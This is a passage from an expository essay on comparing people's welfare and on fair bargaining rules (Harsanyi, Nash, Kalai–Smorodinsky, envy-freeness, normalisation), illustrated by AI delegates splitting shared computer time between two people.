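These results are less damaging for a delegate or an arbitrator than for a philosopher. Carla's exercise may be a decent way to form an opinion about Ana and Ben even if her preferences don't make the opinion true. The legal scholar Matthew Adler proposes something close to this. His judge considers, out of sympathy, what would be good for Ana, rather than imagining becoming her, and takes her tastes into account without treating them as decisive. Greaves and Lederman object that the judge then holds a belief about who is better off, not a preference. That objection matters if we want preferences to explain what being better off is, but much less if we only want to know who should get the computer.

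### Interpretation, needs and capabilities

The philosopher Donald Davidson thought that when we understand another person's behaviour, we already have a basis for comparing their desires with ours. Gandjour (2024) summarises his argument in *Perspectives on interpersonal utility comparisons*. To make sense of what Ben does, we have to attribute beliefs and desires to him, and we do so by projecting some of our own. If Ben gives up an evening with friends to use the computer, we assume he wants to use it about as much as we would if we made the same choice.

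Weintraub replied that interpreting people may require us to give everyone a utility scale with the same two endpoints. But giving Ana and Ben the same endpoints doesn't show that the distance between those endpoints matters equally to both.

The philosopher Mauro Rossi tried to repair the argument. He says that when we interpret people, we assume they would form the same preferences as we would in the same circumstances, and that if this assumption is justified, so are comparisons of how strong people's preferences are. Gandjour objects that a full account must also compare people in different circumstances. Ana has a six-hour job to run and Ben does not, so to apply the sum rule we need to know how her gain in her situation compares with his gain in his. Rossi's assumption has one advantage over Harsanyi's, which is that we can partly check it by seeing whether people in similar circumstances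 choose alike, although we can't check whether they feel alike.

Another reply is to stop measuring gains and losses by preferences. Pivato lists several alternatives: John Rawls's "primary goods", such as rights and income, which are useful for almost any plan of life; Amartya Sen's capabilities, meaning what a person is actually able to do and be; and the quality-adjusted life-years that health economists use. Someone who thinks well-being consists of pleasure can look for similar brain states. If Ana needs the computer to file a claim for sickness benefit before a deadline, and Ben wants to edit holiday videos, a measure based on needs puts her loss well above his, whatever their delegates' scores.

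These measures rely on facts that outsiders can check, which is a large advantage when the two sides don't trust each other. But they have many parts, such as health, income, freedom and friendship, and each part needs a weight before they can be added into one number. Pivato asks what could justify using the same weights for two people with very different goals. Someone has to decide on the weights, a problem Robbins would have recognised. If one person does better on every part, though, the weights don't change who is better off.

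### Harsanyi's theorem and the missing scale

Harsanyi also had an argument that seems to produce a sum of utilities without anyone imagining another person's life. Suppose a judge has to rank outcomes for Ana and Ben. The theorem has three premises:

1. Ana's and Ben's preferences over lotteries each meet the von Neumann–Morgenstern conditions.
2. The judge's ranking of lotteries meets them too.
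3. If Ana and Ben are both indifferent between two lotteries, so is the judge.

Given any utility functions u_A and u_B that represent Ana's and Ben's preferences, there are then fixed weights w_A and w_B such that the judge ranks lotteries by the expected value of

w_A · u_A + w_B · u_B.

The reason is visible on a graph that plots each lottery as a point, with Ana's expected utility on one axis and Ben's on the other. By the third premise, two lotteries at the same point are equally good, so the judge's valuation depends only on the point. A fifty-fifty mixture of two lotteries lies halfway between their points, and because the judge also goes by expected utility, its value is halfway between theirs. The same holds for mixtures in other proportions. The lines that join equally good points must then be straight, parallel and evenly spaced, as they are for a weighted sum of Ana's and Ben's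 utilities.

*Harsanyi's Social Aggregation Theorem and what it means for CEV* applies the theorem to a single AI that acts for all of humanity, but the theorem also covers any other judge, including a platform that hosts Ana's and Ben's delegates. The post replaces Harsanyi's third premise with two others that together imply it: the judge prefers whatever everyone prefers, and everyone ranks at least one pair of options the same way. It then argues that anyone who adds a separate term for equality risks choosing something that everyone opposes.

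That warning depends on the second premise, the one people most often reject. In *Observable Interpersonal Utility Comparisons*, Mononen recounts an objection by the economist Peter Diamond. Suppose Ana and Ben can't split the computer time, so one gets utility 1 and the other gets 0, and the judge considers the two outcomes equally good. Expected utility then implies that tossing a coin is no better than giving the time to Ana. Many people would say the coin toss is fairer because it gives Ben a chance.

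A commenter on the post gives a version that is closer to bargaining. Two parties will fight if they can't agree, and each has a 30 per cent chance of winning everything. If the judge must leave neither party worse off than fighting would, the judge can't declare a winner, because the loser would get 0 instead of the 0.3 that fighting gives on average. A coin toss gives each party 0.5 on average. So the judge has to prefer the toss to a certain win for either side, and no expected-utility ranking allows that.

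Even if we accept all three premises, the theorem doesn't tell us how one person's gain compares with another's. Mononen credits this objection to Sen, Broome and the economist John Weymark. Suppose a judge who satisfies the premises finds X and Z equally good. On the original scores, 10 · w_A must equal 9 · w_B, so Ben's weight is about 1.1 times Ana's. If we then multiply Ben's scores by ten, his preferences stay the same, but the judge now needs 10 · w_A to equal 90 · w_B to rank everything as before, so Ben's weight falls to a ninth of Ana's. The judge's decisions are the same in both cases, so we can't tell from them whether the judge slightly favours Ben, heavily favours Ana or treats them equally.

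Sen and Weymark also doubted whether von Neumann–Morgenstern utilities measure well-being at all. If they don't, a weighted sum of them is not a sum of well-being. To deal with the problem of the weights, Harsanyi brought back direct comparisons, using ratios that convert each person's utilities into a common unit. But the judge then has to make those comparisons by imagination, and the theorem only specifies how to use them.

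Mononen, an economist at Bielefeld University, shows that the weights and the scales can be separated if the judge departs from expected utility in a particular way. His judge considers a set of possible weightings and values each outcome by the weighting that gives it the lowest value. For example, with two people, the judge might add half of the lower score to half of the average, which gives the worse-off person a weight of three-quarters and the other a quarter.

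For this judge, one point gained by whichever of Ana and Ben is worse off makes up for three points lost by the other, so the rate of exchange between their points reverses when Ana overtakes Ben. An observer who sees only the judge's decisions can find the outcomes where the rate reverses, which are those at which the judge treats the two as equally well off. Two such outcomes, one good for both people and one bad for both, are enough to line up the two scales. Under a plain sum the rate never changes, so the observer can't identify these outcomes. Mononen calls the plain sum a "knife-edge case" because any amount of extra concern for the worst-off in this formula, however small, allows the scales to be recovered.

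The result requires that Ana and Ben still follow expected utility themselves, that some lotteries change one person's utility without changing the other's, and that every transfer between them matters to the judge in some situation. The uniqueness also depends on the rule's form, which requires each possible weighting to add up to one. Mononen leaves open whether the method extends to other welfare functions.

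It also doesn't refute Robbins, because the observer recovers the judge's comparison, and the judge could be wrong. That comparison is still useful to know. If a platform divides computer time among thousands of delegates by a rule of this kind, outsiders could work out from its decisions how it compares the principals, even if it has never published a common scale.

### When a rough comparison is enough

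Pivato holds that we can compare some people's situations but not others, a middle position he traces to work by Sen in 1970. Much of the dispute assumes instead that we can compare either everything precisely or nothing at all. If Zara and her family and friends are safe and healthy, while Juan and his family and friends are suffering in a concentration camp, it is fairly uncontroversial that Zara is better off than Juan. If their circumstances are much alike, we may be unable to say who is better off. Pivato models this with an incomplete ranking, which orders some pairs of situations and leaves others unordered.

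The gaps can mean two things, and the same mathematics covers both. There may be a true answer for every pair, but we don't know all of them, in which case more information about Zara and Juan would help. Or some pairs may have no answer, however much information we have.

*Social choice with approximate interpersonal comparison of welfare gains* (Pivato, 2011) extends the idea from levels of welfare to gains, which the sum rule requires. We collect all the utility functions that are consistent with the comparisons we are confident about. One option ranks above another only if its total is larger under every one of these functions.

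If one of Ben's points is again worth k of Ana's, the totals are 10 for X, 6 + 6k for Y and 9k for Z. Nobody knows k, but we may be confident that it lies within some range:

| What we are confident of | Outcomes ruled out | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| k is between 0.1 and 10 | None | Each of the three wins for some k in the range |
| k is between 0.5 and 1.5 | Z | Y's total is higher than Z's throughout |
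| k is between 0.8 and 1.25 | X and Z | Y's total is the highest throughout |
| k is between 3 and 5 | X and Y | Z's total is the highest throughout |

In the second row, someone who can only say that Ben's point is worth between half and one and a half times as much as Ana's can reject giving Ben all ten hours, which the efficiency test could not rule out. The last row might apply if Ben's need were clearly much greater than Ana's, and there even a fairly wide range can settle the question.

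X and Y stay unranked in the second row, which doesn't mean they are equally good. If they were, raising Ana's score at X from 10 to 11 would make X better than Y. But Y's total runs from 9 to 15 across the range, so the two would still be unranked. To choose between them, Ana and Ben need a narrower range or some other way to decide.

### What a delegate would have to know

Before making such a judgement, a delegate needs to understand how much each option is worth to its own principal. In the earlier case where Ana's six-hour job makes five hours worthless to her, the totals become 10, 6k and 9k. Y's total is now lower than Z's whatever k is, so the delegates can reject the even split without comparing Ana with Ben. A delegate that had never asked about the job would have kept defending Y based on a careful estimate of k.

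With Y gone, the only remaining question is whether Ana loses more than Ben does by getting no computer time. The delegates can't tell from Ana's and Ben's scores, for the reasons Jevons gave. They would need to know what each person would do without the machine. Ana might be able to rent another computer for the evening, or she might miss a deadline and lose a contract. Ben might lose only an evening's entertainment. The delegates would also need to know how each person's life is going otherwise, because the same setback can be trivial for one person and serious for another.

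Each delegate starts with only half of these facts. Ana's delegate can ask Ana, but it must rely on Ben's delegate for facts about Ben, and each delegate has a reason to make its own principal's loss sound large. Even if they shared all the facts, they would have to agree on how to use them. A delegate that compares needs and one that tries to imagine each person's disappointment could hear the same account of a missed deadline and a cancelled evening and arrive at different ranges for k.

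## Fair rules that need no common scale

Ana's and Ben's delegates don't have to agree on k if they use a rule whose result doesn't depend on it. Some of these rules measure how much each person gains compared with having no deal. Others compare each person's share with the alternatives, using that person's own values for both. None of these rules compares Ana's points with Ben's, but they rely on other assumptions that people can also reasonably dispute.

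### Nash's bargaining solution

Nash (1950), in *The Bargaining Problem*, considered two people who could cooperate in several ways but only if both consent. If they fail to agree, each gets a fallback, and the two fallbacks together make up the disagreement point. Suppose the office keeps the shared computer locked until Ana and Ben agree, so each gets 0 without a deal. The Nash bargaining solution is the outcome that maximises

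(u_A − d_A) · (u_B − d_B),

where u_A and u_B are the two people's utilities from the deal and d_A and d_B are their utilities without one. If we use the delegates' scores as utilities, the product is 0 at X, 36 at Y and 0 at Z.

Y also beats every lottery over the three outcomes. If some probability shifts from Y to X, Ben loses one and a half points for each point Ana gains. Both start at 6, so the product falls. If it shifts from Y to Z, Ana loses two points for each point Ben gains, so the product falls again.

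Multiplying all of Ben's scores by ten makes every product ten times larger (0, 360 and 0), so Y still wins. Adding ten to all of his scores also raises his fallback by ten, so his gains over it stay the same. Nash's solution therefore stays at Y under all the rescalings that made the sum and minimum rules switch between X, Y and Z. For small changes, the product goes up when one person's gain rises by a larger percentage than the other's falls, and percentages have no unit.

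Nash's own example was a barter between Bill and Jack, who together own nine small items. Under his solution, Bill hands over a book, a whip, a ball and a bat in exchange for a pen, a toy and a knife. Bill gains 12 points and Jack gains 5. This doesn't mean Bill did better, because Nash chose the units of both scales arbitrarily.

Nash derived the product from conditions that he thought any reasonable solution should meet. Kıbrıs (2008), in *Cooperative Game Theoretical Approaches to Negotiation and Group Decision*, gives them in their modern form:

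1. Pareto optimality: the rule always picks a Pareto-optimal outcome.
2. Symmetry: if swapping the two people would leave the available pairs of utilities and the disagreement point unchanged, both get the same utility.
3. Scale invariance: rescaling either person's utilities does not change which outcome the rule picks.
4. Contraction independence: if some options disappear but the chosen one remains, the choice stays the same.

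Many writers call the last condition "independence of irrelevant alternatives", but it is not Arrow's condition of that name, which Nash's solution violates.

Nash's solution is the only one that meets all four conditions, and the example shows why. Dividing each person's scores by their score at Y turns Y into (1, 1), X into (1.67, 0) and Z into (0, 1.5), so no outcome or lottery has a sum above 2. If Ana and Ben could have any two non-negative scores that add up to 2 or less, the set of options would be symmetric, and the first two conditions would require choosing (1, 1). The real options are part of this larger set and include (1, 1), so by contraction independence it is still the choice. By scale invariance, the choice stays the same when we return to the original scores, where (1, 1) is Y.

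### Kalai and Smorodinsky's alternative

Contraction independence is the most disputed of the four conditions. Kalai and Smorodinsky proposed a solution that drops it in *Other Solutions to Nash's Bargaining Problem* (1975). Their rule first finds the most each person could get from any deal that leaves the other no worse off than having no deal, which is 10 for Ana and 9 for Ben. It then gives each person the same fraction of the distance from their fallback to their maximum, and makes that fraction as large as possible.

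The largest possible fraction here is 62.5 per cent, which gives Ana an expected score of 6.25 and Ben 5.625. The delegates reach it by agreeing on a lottery with a 15 in 16 chance of Y and a 1 in 16 chance of X. Multiplying Ben's scores by ten also multiplies his maximum by ten, so the fraction doesn't change.

The two rules react differently when the options change:

| Situation | Nash (Ana, Ben) | Kalai–Smorodinsky (Ana, Ben) |
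|---|---|---|
| Original scores | 6, 6 | 6.25, 5.625 |
| Ben's scores multiplied by ten | 6, 60 | 6.25, 56.25 |
| Z is no longer available | 6, 6 | 7.14, 4.29 |
| A new option gives Ana 9 and Ben 5 | 9, 5 | 6.69, 6.02 |

Suppose the office bans Ben from taking all ten hours, which removes Z. Neither rule gave Z any probability, yet under Kalai and Smorodinsky's rule Ben now loses more than a point, because his maximum has dropped from 9 to 6. Nash would object that if two people would settle on Y with every option open, they should be willing to rule out the other options in advance. But Ben could have offered to give up Z if Ana gave up X, and without Z he has less to concede.

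Now suppose Z is available again, and a technician finds a way to run both people's jobs at once, with priority for Ana's. This new option is worth 9 to Ana and 5 to Ben. Nash's solution switches to it because Ana's gain rises by half and Ben's falls by only a sixth. Ben can complain that he has lost a point even though the options have improved and Ana's maximum is still 10. Kalai and Smorodinsky's condition of individual monotonicity rules this out by requiring that added options never hurt a person as long as the other's maximum stays the same.

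Kıbrıs explains that, for two people, Kalai and Smorodinsky's rule is the only one that satisfies both individual monotonicity and Nash's first three conditions. Choosing between their rule and Nash's therefore means choosing between individual monotonicity and contraction independence. I think Ben's complaint has some merit, but the remedy is awkward because it reaches 6.69 and 6.02 through a lottery with about a one in four chance of Z, where Ana gets nothing, although a deal worth 9 and 5 was available for certain.

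### When one person has a better fallback

Neither rule depends on units, but both depend heavily on what happens if the talks fail. Suppose the office will rent Ana another machine if the talks fail, and only then, and the rental is worth 5 to her. The disagreement point moves from (0, 0) to (5, 0). Nash's solution moves from (6, 6) to (7.5, 3.75), a lottery with a 62.5 per cent chance of Y and a 37.5 per cent chance of X. Kalai and Smorodinsky's solution also shifts in Ana's favour, to about (7.68, 3.48).

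Nash's rule now measures Ana's gain from 5 instead of 0. At Y she gains only 1, so raising her score to 7.5 multiplies her gain by 2.5, while Ben keeps five-eighths of his gain. The shared computer has become no more useful to Ana and no less useful to Ben.

A voluntary deal has to make some allowance for the rental, because Ana would refuse anything worth less than 5. But Y gives her 6, so she would accept it, and a rule that treated her fallback only as a minimum would still select Y. The extra 1.5 points come from counting gains from her fallback, and aren't needed to keep her from refusing the deal.

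Whether that is fair depends partly on what the solution is for. Kıbrıs distinguishes a description of what negotiators will agree on from a prescription that an arbitrator might give them. Nash meant his solution as a description. Binmore, Rubinstein and Wolinsky supported that reading in 1986 by showing that if two people take turns making offers, their agreement approaches the Nash solution as they become more patient. This is a reason to expect Ana to do well out of her rental, but it doesn't show that she deserves to.

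The effect can be extreme. The philosopher Richard Braithwaite used Nash's bargaining problem in a 1954 lecture to argue for a particular fair division, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Game Theory and Ethics*. His example involves two musicians in adjoining rooms, Luke and Matthew, who disturb each other if they play at the same time. Luke prefers silence to both of them playing, while Matthew has the opposite preference. If both play whenever they fail to agree, the Nash solution gives Luke a share of 1/14 and Matthew 13/14, according to the encyclopedia's *Notes to Game Theory and Ethics*.

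John Rawls objected that this kind of bargaining rewards people for their "threat advantage" and that it has too many rival solutions. *Justice as Optimific Bargaining* tries to answer the objection about threats by having the parties first choose disagreement points that serve as rights and equalise their bargaining power. They then bargain only over what is left. Ana and Ben, for example, might agree that neither may use a private rental to get more of the office machine. They would need to agree on which advantages to set aside, a moral question that Nash's conditions don't settle.

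Attitudes to risk also affect the result. In an example from Kıbrıs, the European Union and a candidate country bargain over a tariff that the candidate wants high and the Union wants low. When the two sides are neutral about risk, both rules set the tariff at half the maximum. When the candidate is more cautious, the tariff falls to a third of the maximum under Nash's solution and to 38 per cent under Kalai and Smorodinsky's rule. So a delegate that faithfully represents a cautious principal can get less for her under either rule.

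### Tests that each person makes on their own scale

Other standards of fairness depend only on the shares, not on threats. A division is envy-free if nobody would prefer someone else's share to their own. Ana judges both shares by her scale and Ben judges both by his, so the two scales never need to be compared. Y is envy-free, since each gets five hours. X is not, because Ben gets none and would rather have Ana's ten hours, and neither is Z, because Ana gets none and would rather have Ben's ten.

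An outcome chosen by a bargaining rule can also fail the test. Under Kalai and Smorodinsky's lottery, Ana and Ben probably get five hours each, but there is a 1 in 16 chance that Ana gets ten and Ben gets none. Ben would prefer Ana's side of the lottery, so it fails the test.

A division is proportional if each of n people gets at least 1/n of what the whole would be worth to them, counting an empty share as 0. Y is proportional because it gives Ana 60 per cent of her value for all ten hours and Ben 67 per cent of his. The Nash solution with Ana's rental is not proportional because it gives Ben only 42 per cent, which is less than half.

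Proportionality can rule out a division that envy-freeness allows. In the earlier case where five hours are worthless to Ana, Y remains envy-free because Ben's five hours would be equally useless to her. But Y gives her 0 per cent of her value for the whole, and proportionality requires at least half. Tossing a coin between X and Z would give each of them exactly half on average, and both bargaining rules pick the coin toss on those corrected scores.

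Shared computers often have several resources to divide, such as processor cores and memory. In *Dominant Resource Fairness* (2011), Ghodsi and colleagues proposed a rule for dividing them. A user's dominant resource is the one for which their tasks need the largest fraction of the total supply. The rule gives each user the same fraction of their own dominant resource.

Suppose the machine has 18 cores and 36 gigabytes of memory. Each of Ana's tasks needs one core and 4 gigabytes, and each of Ben's needs three cores and 1 gigabyte. Memory is dominant for Ana, at a ninth of the total per task, and cores are dominant for Ben, at a sixth. The rule gives Ana six tasks and Ben four:

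| | Cores | Memory (GB) | Dominant share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana, six tasks | 6 | 24 | 24/36 = two-thirds |
| Ben, four tasks | 12 | 4 | 12/18 = two-thirds |

If they had split each resource in half, Ana could have completed four whole tasks and Ben three. Neither envies the other under the rule, because Ana could run only one task with Ben's share and Ben only two with hers. The delegates need to know what each task requires, but not how much a task matters to anyone. The allocation is the same even if Ana's tasks are for a sickness-benefit claim and Ben's are for holiday videos.

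These tests don't need a common scale, but they do assume that people have equal entitlements. Both the 1/n in proportionality and the choice to equalise dominant shares depend on a judgement about what each person is due. Schemes that give everyone an equal budget of artificial currency rely on the same assumption. It is plausible when two colleagues share an office machine, but less so if Ana paid for three-quarters of it.

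Nash's rule can accommodate unequal claims by raising each person's gain to a power. Kıbrıs interprets these powers as bargaining power, but an arbitrator could also use them to represent entitlements. With fallbacks of 0 and powers of three-quarters for Ana and a quarter for Ben, the weighted rule gives (7.5, 3.75), the same result as the ordinary rule gives when Ana has the rental. Someone who saw only the result couldn't tell whether Ana owned most of the computer or had the rental as a fallback.

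### Nash welfare in reinforcement learning

Researchers in reinforcement learning have adopted Nash's product for much the same reason. They usually train one policy, a rule for choosing actions, that affects several people with different rewards. This is the single-system case rather than Ana and Ben's, but the problem with scales is similar. In this field, "Nash welfare" usually means the product of everyone's rewards, or its nth root for n people, which ranks options the same way.

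Fan, Peng and colleagues (2023), in *Welfare and Fairness in Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning*, start with the example of a delivery company whose AI system makes more deliveries overall but neglects some neighbourhoods. When the engineers increase the reward for deliveries there, service gets worse elsewhere. Maximising Nash welfare, the product of the customers' rewards, avoids this kind of tuning, because multiplying one customer's rewards by a constant does not change which policy is best.

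The advantage holds only if zero on each person's scale stands for their fallback. Suppose Ana's scores were 20, 16 and 10, with 10 as her fallback, and a developer multiplied them by Ben's scores without first subtracting the 10. The products for X, Y and Z would be 0, 96 and 90, but a lottery with a one in three chance of Z and a two in three chance of Y would win with 98. Ana would lose out because her delegate's scale put her fallback at 10 instead of 0.

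Mandal and Gan (2023), in *Socially Fair Reinforcement Learning*, prove that Nash welfare meets four conditions and that any other measure meeting them ranks policies the same way. One condition is that the comparison of two policies may depend only on the ratio of each person's value under one policy to their value under the other. Multiplying someone's rewards by a constant doesn't change these ratios, but adding a constant does. Mandal and Gan assume rewards between 0 and 1, which sets a zero point but doesn't show that zero is equivalent to having no deal.

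The gap matters when developers learn rewards from people's choices, because those choices don't determine the constant added to each reward. In *Provable Pluralistic Alignment*, Zhong, Gao and colleagues (2024) learn a separate reward function for each party and then maximise Nash welfare. They add a fixed constant to every reward to keep it positive, and note that different constants may lead to different policies.

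A large constant can even bring back the dependence on units. Suppose a developer adds 100 to everyone's scores and treats the results as gains. The product becomes

(100 + a) · (100 + b) = 10,000 + 100 · (a + b) + a · b,

in which the sum of the scores now counts for far more than their product. On the original scores, the results for X, Y and Z are 11,000, 11,236 and 10,900, so Y wins. If Ben's delegate happens to use scores ten times larger, they are 11,000, 16,960 and 19,000, and Z wins, just as it did under the sum rule.

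Each delegate can remove the unknown constant by including "no deal" among the options it asks its principal to compare, then subtracting the learned reward for no deal from all the others. The unit then no longer matters either. This works only if everyone knows what no deal would mean, and it gives the better-placed principal the same advantage that Ana got from her rental.

*Navigating the Social Welfare Frontier* (Kim, Moondra and colleagues, 2025) lists independence of scale among the properties of a family of welfare functions that includes Nash welfare, the minimum and the plain average. For the average, this can only mean that multiplying everyone's rewards by the same number makes no difference. The property doesn't help when Ana's and Ben's delegates use different units.

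Researchers also have to decide whether to judge a lottery before or after the draw. A coin toss between X and Z gives expected scores of 5 and 4.5, with a product of 22.5, but either result leaves someone with 0, which makes the product 0. Fan and colleagues calculate the welfare of each final result and then take the average, so that a policy can't count as fair when every actual run of it is unfair. They prove that finding a policy arbitrarily close to the best by this standard is computationally intractable in general, whereas earlier work had found an efficient method for maximising the Nash welfare of expected rewards.

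### When fair delegates disagree

When several rules are defensible, two agents may be willing to cooperate, and each may follow a rule that treats both sides impartially, but they can still fail to agree because their rules differ. Stastny, Lyzhov and colleagues (2021) call this normative disagreement. In *Normative Disagreement as a Challenge for Cooperative AI*, they study it in agents that different principals train separately and that meet only after deployment.

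Suppose Ana's delegate uses the Kalai-Smorodinsky rule and Ben's uses the Nash rule, with no rental and both fallbacks at 0. Ana's delegate proposes 6.25 for Ana and 5.625 for Ben, while Ben's proposes 6 for each. The proposals differ only by a 1 in 16 chance of X, but no lottery gives both 6.25 to Ana and 6 to Ben. If both delegates hold out, the computer stays locked and each person gets 0.

If the delegates swapped rules, Ana's would ask for 6 and Ben's for 5.625, and they could meet both demands with some left over. The danger is that each delegate will follow the rule that suits its own principal, as one would expect. The economist Barry Nalebuff (2019) describes a negotiation over how to split a $5 million saving with a partner 2,000 times larger. He writes that when two ways of looking at such a problem give different answers, each side will choose the one that favours it.

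Stastny and colleagues tested how much damage such differences do, using rules that maximise the sum of rewards or penalise inequality. In one game, two players get nothing unless they choose the same option. One option gives them rewards of 4 and 1, and the other gives them 2 each. The sum rule selects the first option, and the minimum rule selects the second. A coin toss between the two options has the highest Nash product, at 4.5.

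Separately trained agents usually cooperated in games with a single obvious way to do so, such as the repeated prisoner's dilemma. In the unequal bargaining games, they did slightly worse with partners that followed the same rule and much worse with partners that followed a different one. In a coin-collecting game, some agents treated a partner's attempt at fairness as cheating and punished it.

The researchers then gave agents a set of acceptable rules and let them switch when a partner seemed to be following a different rule in good faith. In the two-option game, coordination failed only when the two agents' sets had no rule in common. But flexible agents are easy to exploit. If Ben's delegate accepts either Nash or Kalai–Smorodinsky and Ana's accepts only Kalai–Smorodinsky, Ben will always get 5.625. That is much better than 0, but this outcome rewards Ana's delegate for being stubborn.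 The experiments also assumed that each agent knew the other's rewards, but real delegates often won't know them.

The delegates could instead adopt a procedure for reconciling their rules. Kıbrıs describes one by the economist Eric van Damme. Each side names a rule, and nobody may receive more than their own rule gives them. If the proposals conflict, both sides apply their rules again to the options that remain. Ana's claim under Kalai and Smorodinsky's rule falls from 6.25 to 6.10, then to 6.04, and continues toward 6, while Nash's rule keeps picking Y. Van Damme showed that for a large class of rules, the only equilibrium is for both sides to name Nash's rule.

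This supports Nash's rule less than it seems to, because the procedure works by removing options. Removing options doesn't change what Nash's rule selects as long as its choice remains available, but it can change what Kalai and Smorodinsky's rule selects. Someone who rejects contraction independence therefore has little reason to accept the procedure as neutral.

People may find it easier to agree on a rule before they know which case will come up. Ana does better under Kalai and Smorodinsky's rule on the original scores, and much better under Nash's once the technician's option is available. If she and Ben expect to share the computer for years, neither can easily tell which rule will favour them overall, so each has less reason to insist on a particular rule.

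## Putting different reward scales on a common footing

The sum rule needs a figure for k, the worth of one of Ben's points in Ana's. Normalisation supplies one without any enquiry into their lives. It fixes each person's scale by a common rule, using only that person's own scores, and then adds up the results. Rescaling stops mattering, because if Ben's delegate multiplies his scores by ten, the rule divides them by a number ten times as large. (Sourbut and colleagues also normalise scores, but to measure how well a delegate matches its own principal.)

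### Three rules

Write u(o) for a person's score for outcome o, and min, max and mean for the lowest, highest and average score that the person gives to the outcomes on the list. Range normalisation puts everyone's worst outcome at 0 and best at 1:

(u(o) − min) / (max − min).

Variance normalisation gives everyone's scores the same spread around their average. With m outcomes on the list, all counted equally, it uses

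(u(o) − mean) / s, where s = √(Σ (u(o) − mean)² / m).

The number s is the standard deviation, and its square is the variance. Unit-sum normalisation puts everyone's worst outcome at 0 and makes each person's scores add up to 1:

(u(o) − min) / Σ (u(o) − min).

Subtracting a constant doesn't change the sum rule's choice, so only the divisors matter, and Ana's divisor over Ben's gives k. On the original scores for X, Y and Z, the three rules hardly differ:

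| Rule | Ana's divisor | Ben's divisor | k | Totals for X, Y, Z |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Range | 10 | 9 | 1.11 | 1, 1.27, 1 |
| Variance | 4.11 | 3.74 | 1.10 | 2.43, 3.06, 2.41 |
| Unit-sum | 16 | 15 | 1.07 | 0.625, 0.775, 0.6 |

(The variance totals leave out the subtraction of the mean.) All three pick Y, as any k between two-thirds and 2 would.

These normalisation methods don't always pick the same outcome. For example, Ana's utilities for four other outcomes, A, B, C and D, might be 1, 0.05, 0 and 0, and Ben's might be 0, 1, 1 and 0. Both scales already run from 0 to 1, so range normalisation doesn't change them, and B wins with a total of 1.05 against 1 for A. Variance normalisation divides each person's utilities by their standard deviation, which is about 0.43 for Ana and 0.5 for Ben. The totals are then about 2.35 for A and 2.12 for B, so A wins. A also wins under unit-sum normalisation,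 by 0.95 to 0.55.

B wins only if k is above 0.95, so it wins under range normalisation, which sets k at 1, but not under variance normalisation (0.85) or unit-sum normalisation (about 0.53). Ben values half of the outcomes at 1 and the other half at 0, which is the widest spread that a scale from 0 to 1 can have. Variance normalisation shrinks his scale because of this spread, while range normalisation uses only the highest and lowest values.

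Other divisors are possible. *Preference Elicitation for Policy Optimization and Application to Aligning Heart Transplantation* (2026) describes each stakeholder's view of how to allocate donor hearts as a list of weights on considerations. It scales every list to the same length (the square root of the sum of the squared weights) and averages them. The choice of divisor can change which option wins, so anyone who normalises needs a reason for their choice.

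### Relative utilitarianism

Economists use the name relative utilitarianism for rescaling each person's utilities to run from 0 to 1 and then adding them up. The scale is older than the name, and Kenneth Arrow credited it to Abraham Kaplan in 1951, according to *Fair Utilitarianism* (Fleurbaey and Zuber, 2021). *Relative Utilitarianism* (Dhillon and Mertens, 1999) showed that relative utilitarianism is the only rule that meets a set of weakened versions of Arrow's conditions. One of these conditions is independence of irrelevant alternatives, which in its original form prevents a rule from taking into account how strongly anyone prefers X to Y.

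A simpler derivation comes from Börgers and Choo (2017), in *Revealed Relative Utilitarianism*. They begin with Harsanyi's weighted sum, put everyone on a 0-to-1 scale, and ask what a judge's choices reveal about the weights. Suppose the judge can shift one percentage point of probability from Ana's worst outcome to her best without affecting anyone else. How many points would the judge have to shift from Ben's best outcome to his worst to cancel this out? Three conditions together force the answer to be one:

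- The rate of exchange between two people depends only on those two people's preferences.
- The rate stays the same if people merely change their minds about a redundant outcome, meaning one that everybody finds exactly as good as some one lottery over the others.
- The judge ignores people's names.

None of these conditions mentions comparing people, yet the result compares them completely. Dhillon (1995), in *Extended Paretian Rules and Relative Utilitarianism*, noticed the same puzzle in a similar derivation. She concluded that if any single condition brings the comparison in, it must be the one about names, because it rules out using different scales for different people. That condition is stronger than it sounds, because the judge here sees only Ana's and Ben's preferences. Ignoring their names therefore means ignoring everything else about them, including what the computer is for.

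Karni and Weymark (2024), in *Impartiality and Relative Utilitarianism*, make the comparison explicit. They measure how strongly someone prefers one lottery to another by the difference between the two on that person's 0-to-1 scale. Moving from Z to Y, for example, is worth as much to Ana as a 60-percentage-point rise in her chance of getting X instead of Z. Their impartiality condition requires the judge to be indifferent between two lotteries when two people disagree about them with equal strength and everyone else is indifferent. Together with Harsanyi's premises, this almost immediately implies equal weights, because a gain of 0.3 for Ana must always cancel a loss of 0.3 for Ben.

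Karni and Weymark say that their measure of strength is a normative judgement. It treats people as if they had the same capacity for well-being "even if they do not", which they defend on ethical grounds, as Robbins did. Their version also fits Ana and Ben best because it works for two people. Börgers and Choo's version requires at least three people, and more than six times as many outcomes as people.

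### Equal say

Another argument for normalising scales is that it gives each person one vote. *Justifications of Welfare Guarantees under Normalized Utilities* (Aziz, 2019) collects this and other reasons computer scientists give for normalising, usually by the unit-sum rule, under which each voter has a total of 1 to spread over the alternatives. Nobody can then dominate the sum of scores by multiplying all their own by a thousand. When people divide a set of items whose values add up, a normalised score also shows what fraction of the total value each person received, by their own valuation.

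In that last use, the values of the items, not of the outcomes, add up to 1. The best outcome is getting every item, worth 1, and the worst is getting none, worth 0, so the result is the same as range normalisation.

Aziz adds a use for the range-normalised total that even Robbins could accept, since here it only helps to show how far an option is from being Pareto-optimal. Tossing a coin between X and Z has a total of 1, which is 79 per cent of Y's 1.27, so no alternative can give both Ana and Ben more than 1.27 times what the coin toss gives them, whatever units their delegates use. Y, for instance, gives Ana 1.2 times as much and Ben 1.33 times.

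When the total of 1 covers outcomes, the unit-sum rule has an odd bias against people who would be happy with many of them. Suppose there are four outcomes. Ana wants only A and scores them 1, 0, 0 and 0, while Ben wants anything but A and scores them 0, 1, 1 and 1. Their preferences are exact opposites, and range and variance normalisation both produce a tie. The unit-sum rule divides Ben's scores by 3, so A wins with a total of 1 against a third for each of the other outcomes.

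In *Statistical normalization methods in interpersonal and intertheoretic comparisons*, Cotton-Barratt, MacAskill and Ord reject the rule for this reason and tentatively favour normalizing by variance. They mainly discuss one person who is unsure which moral theory is right, but comparing theories raises the same problem as comparing people, because each has its own scale. They look for a rule that gives every scale equal say, and offer two ways to define this precisely.

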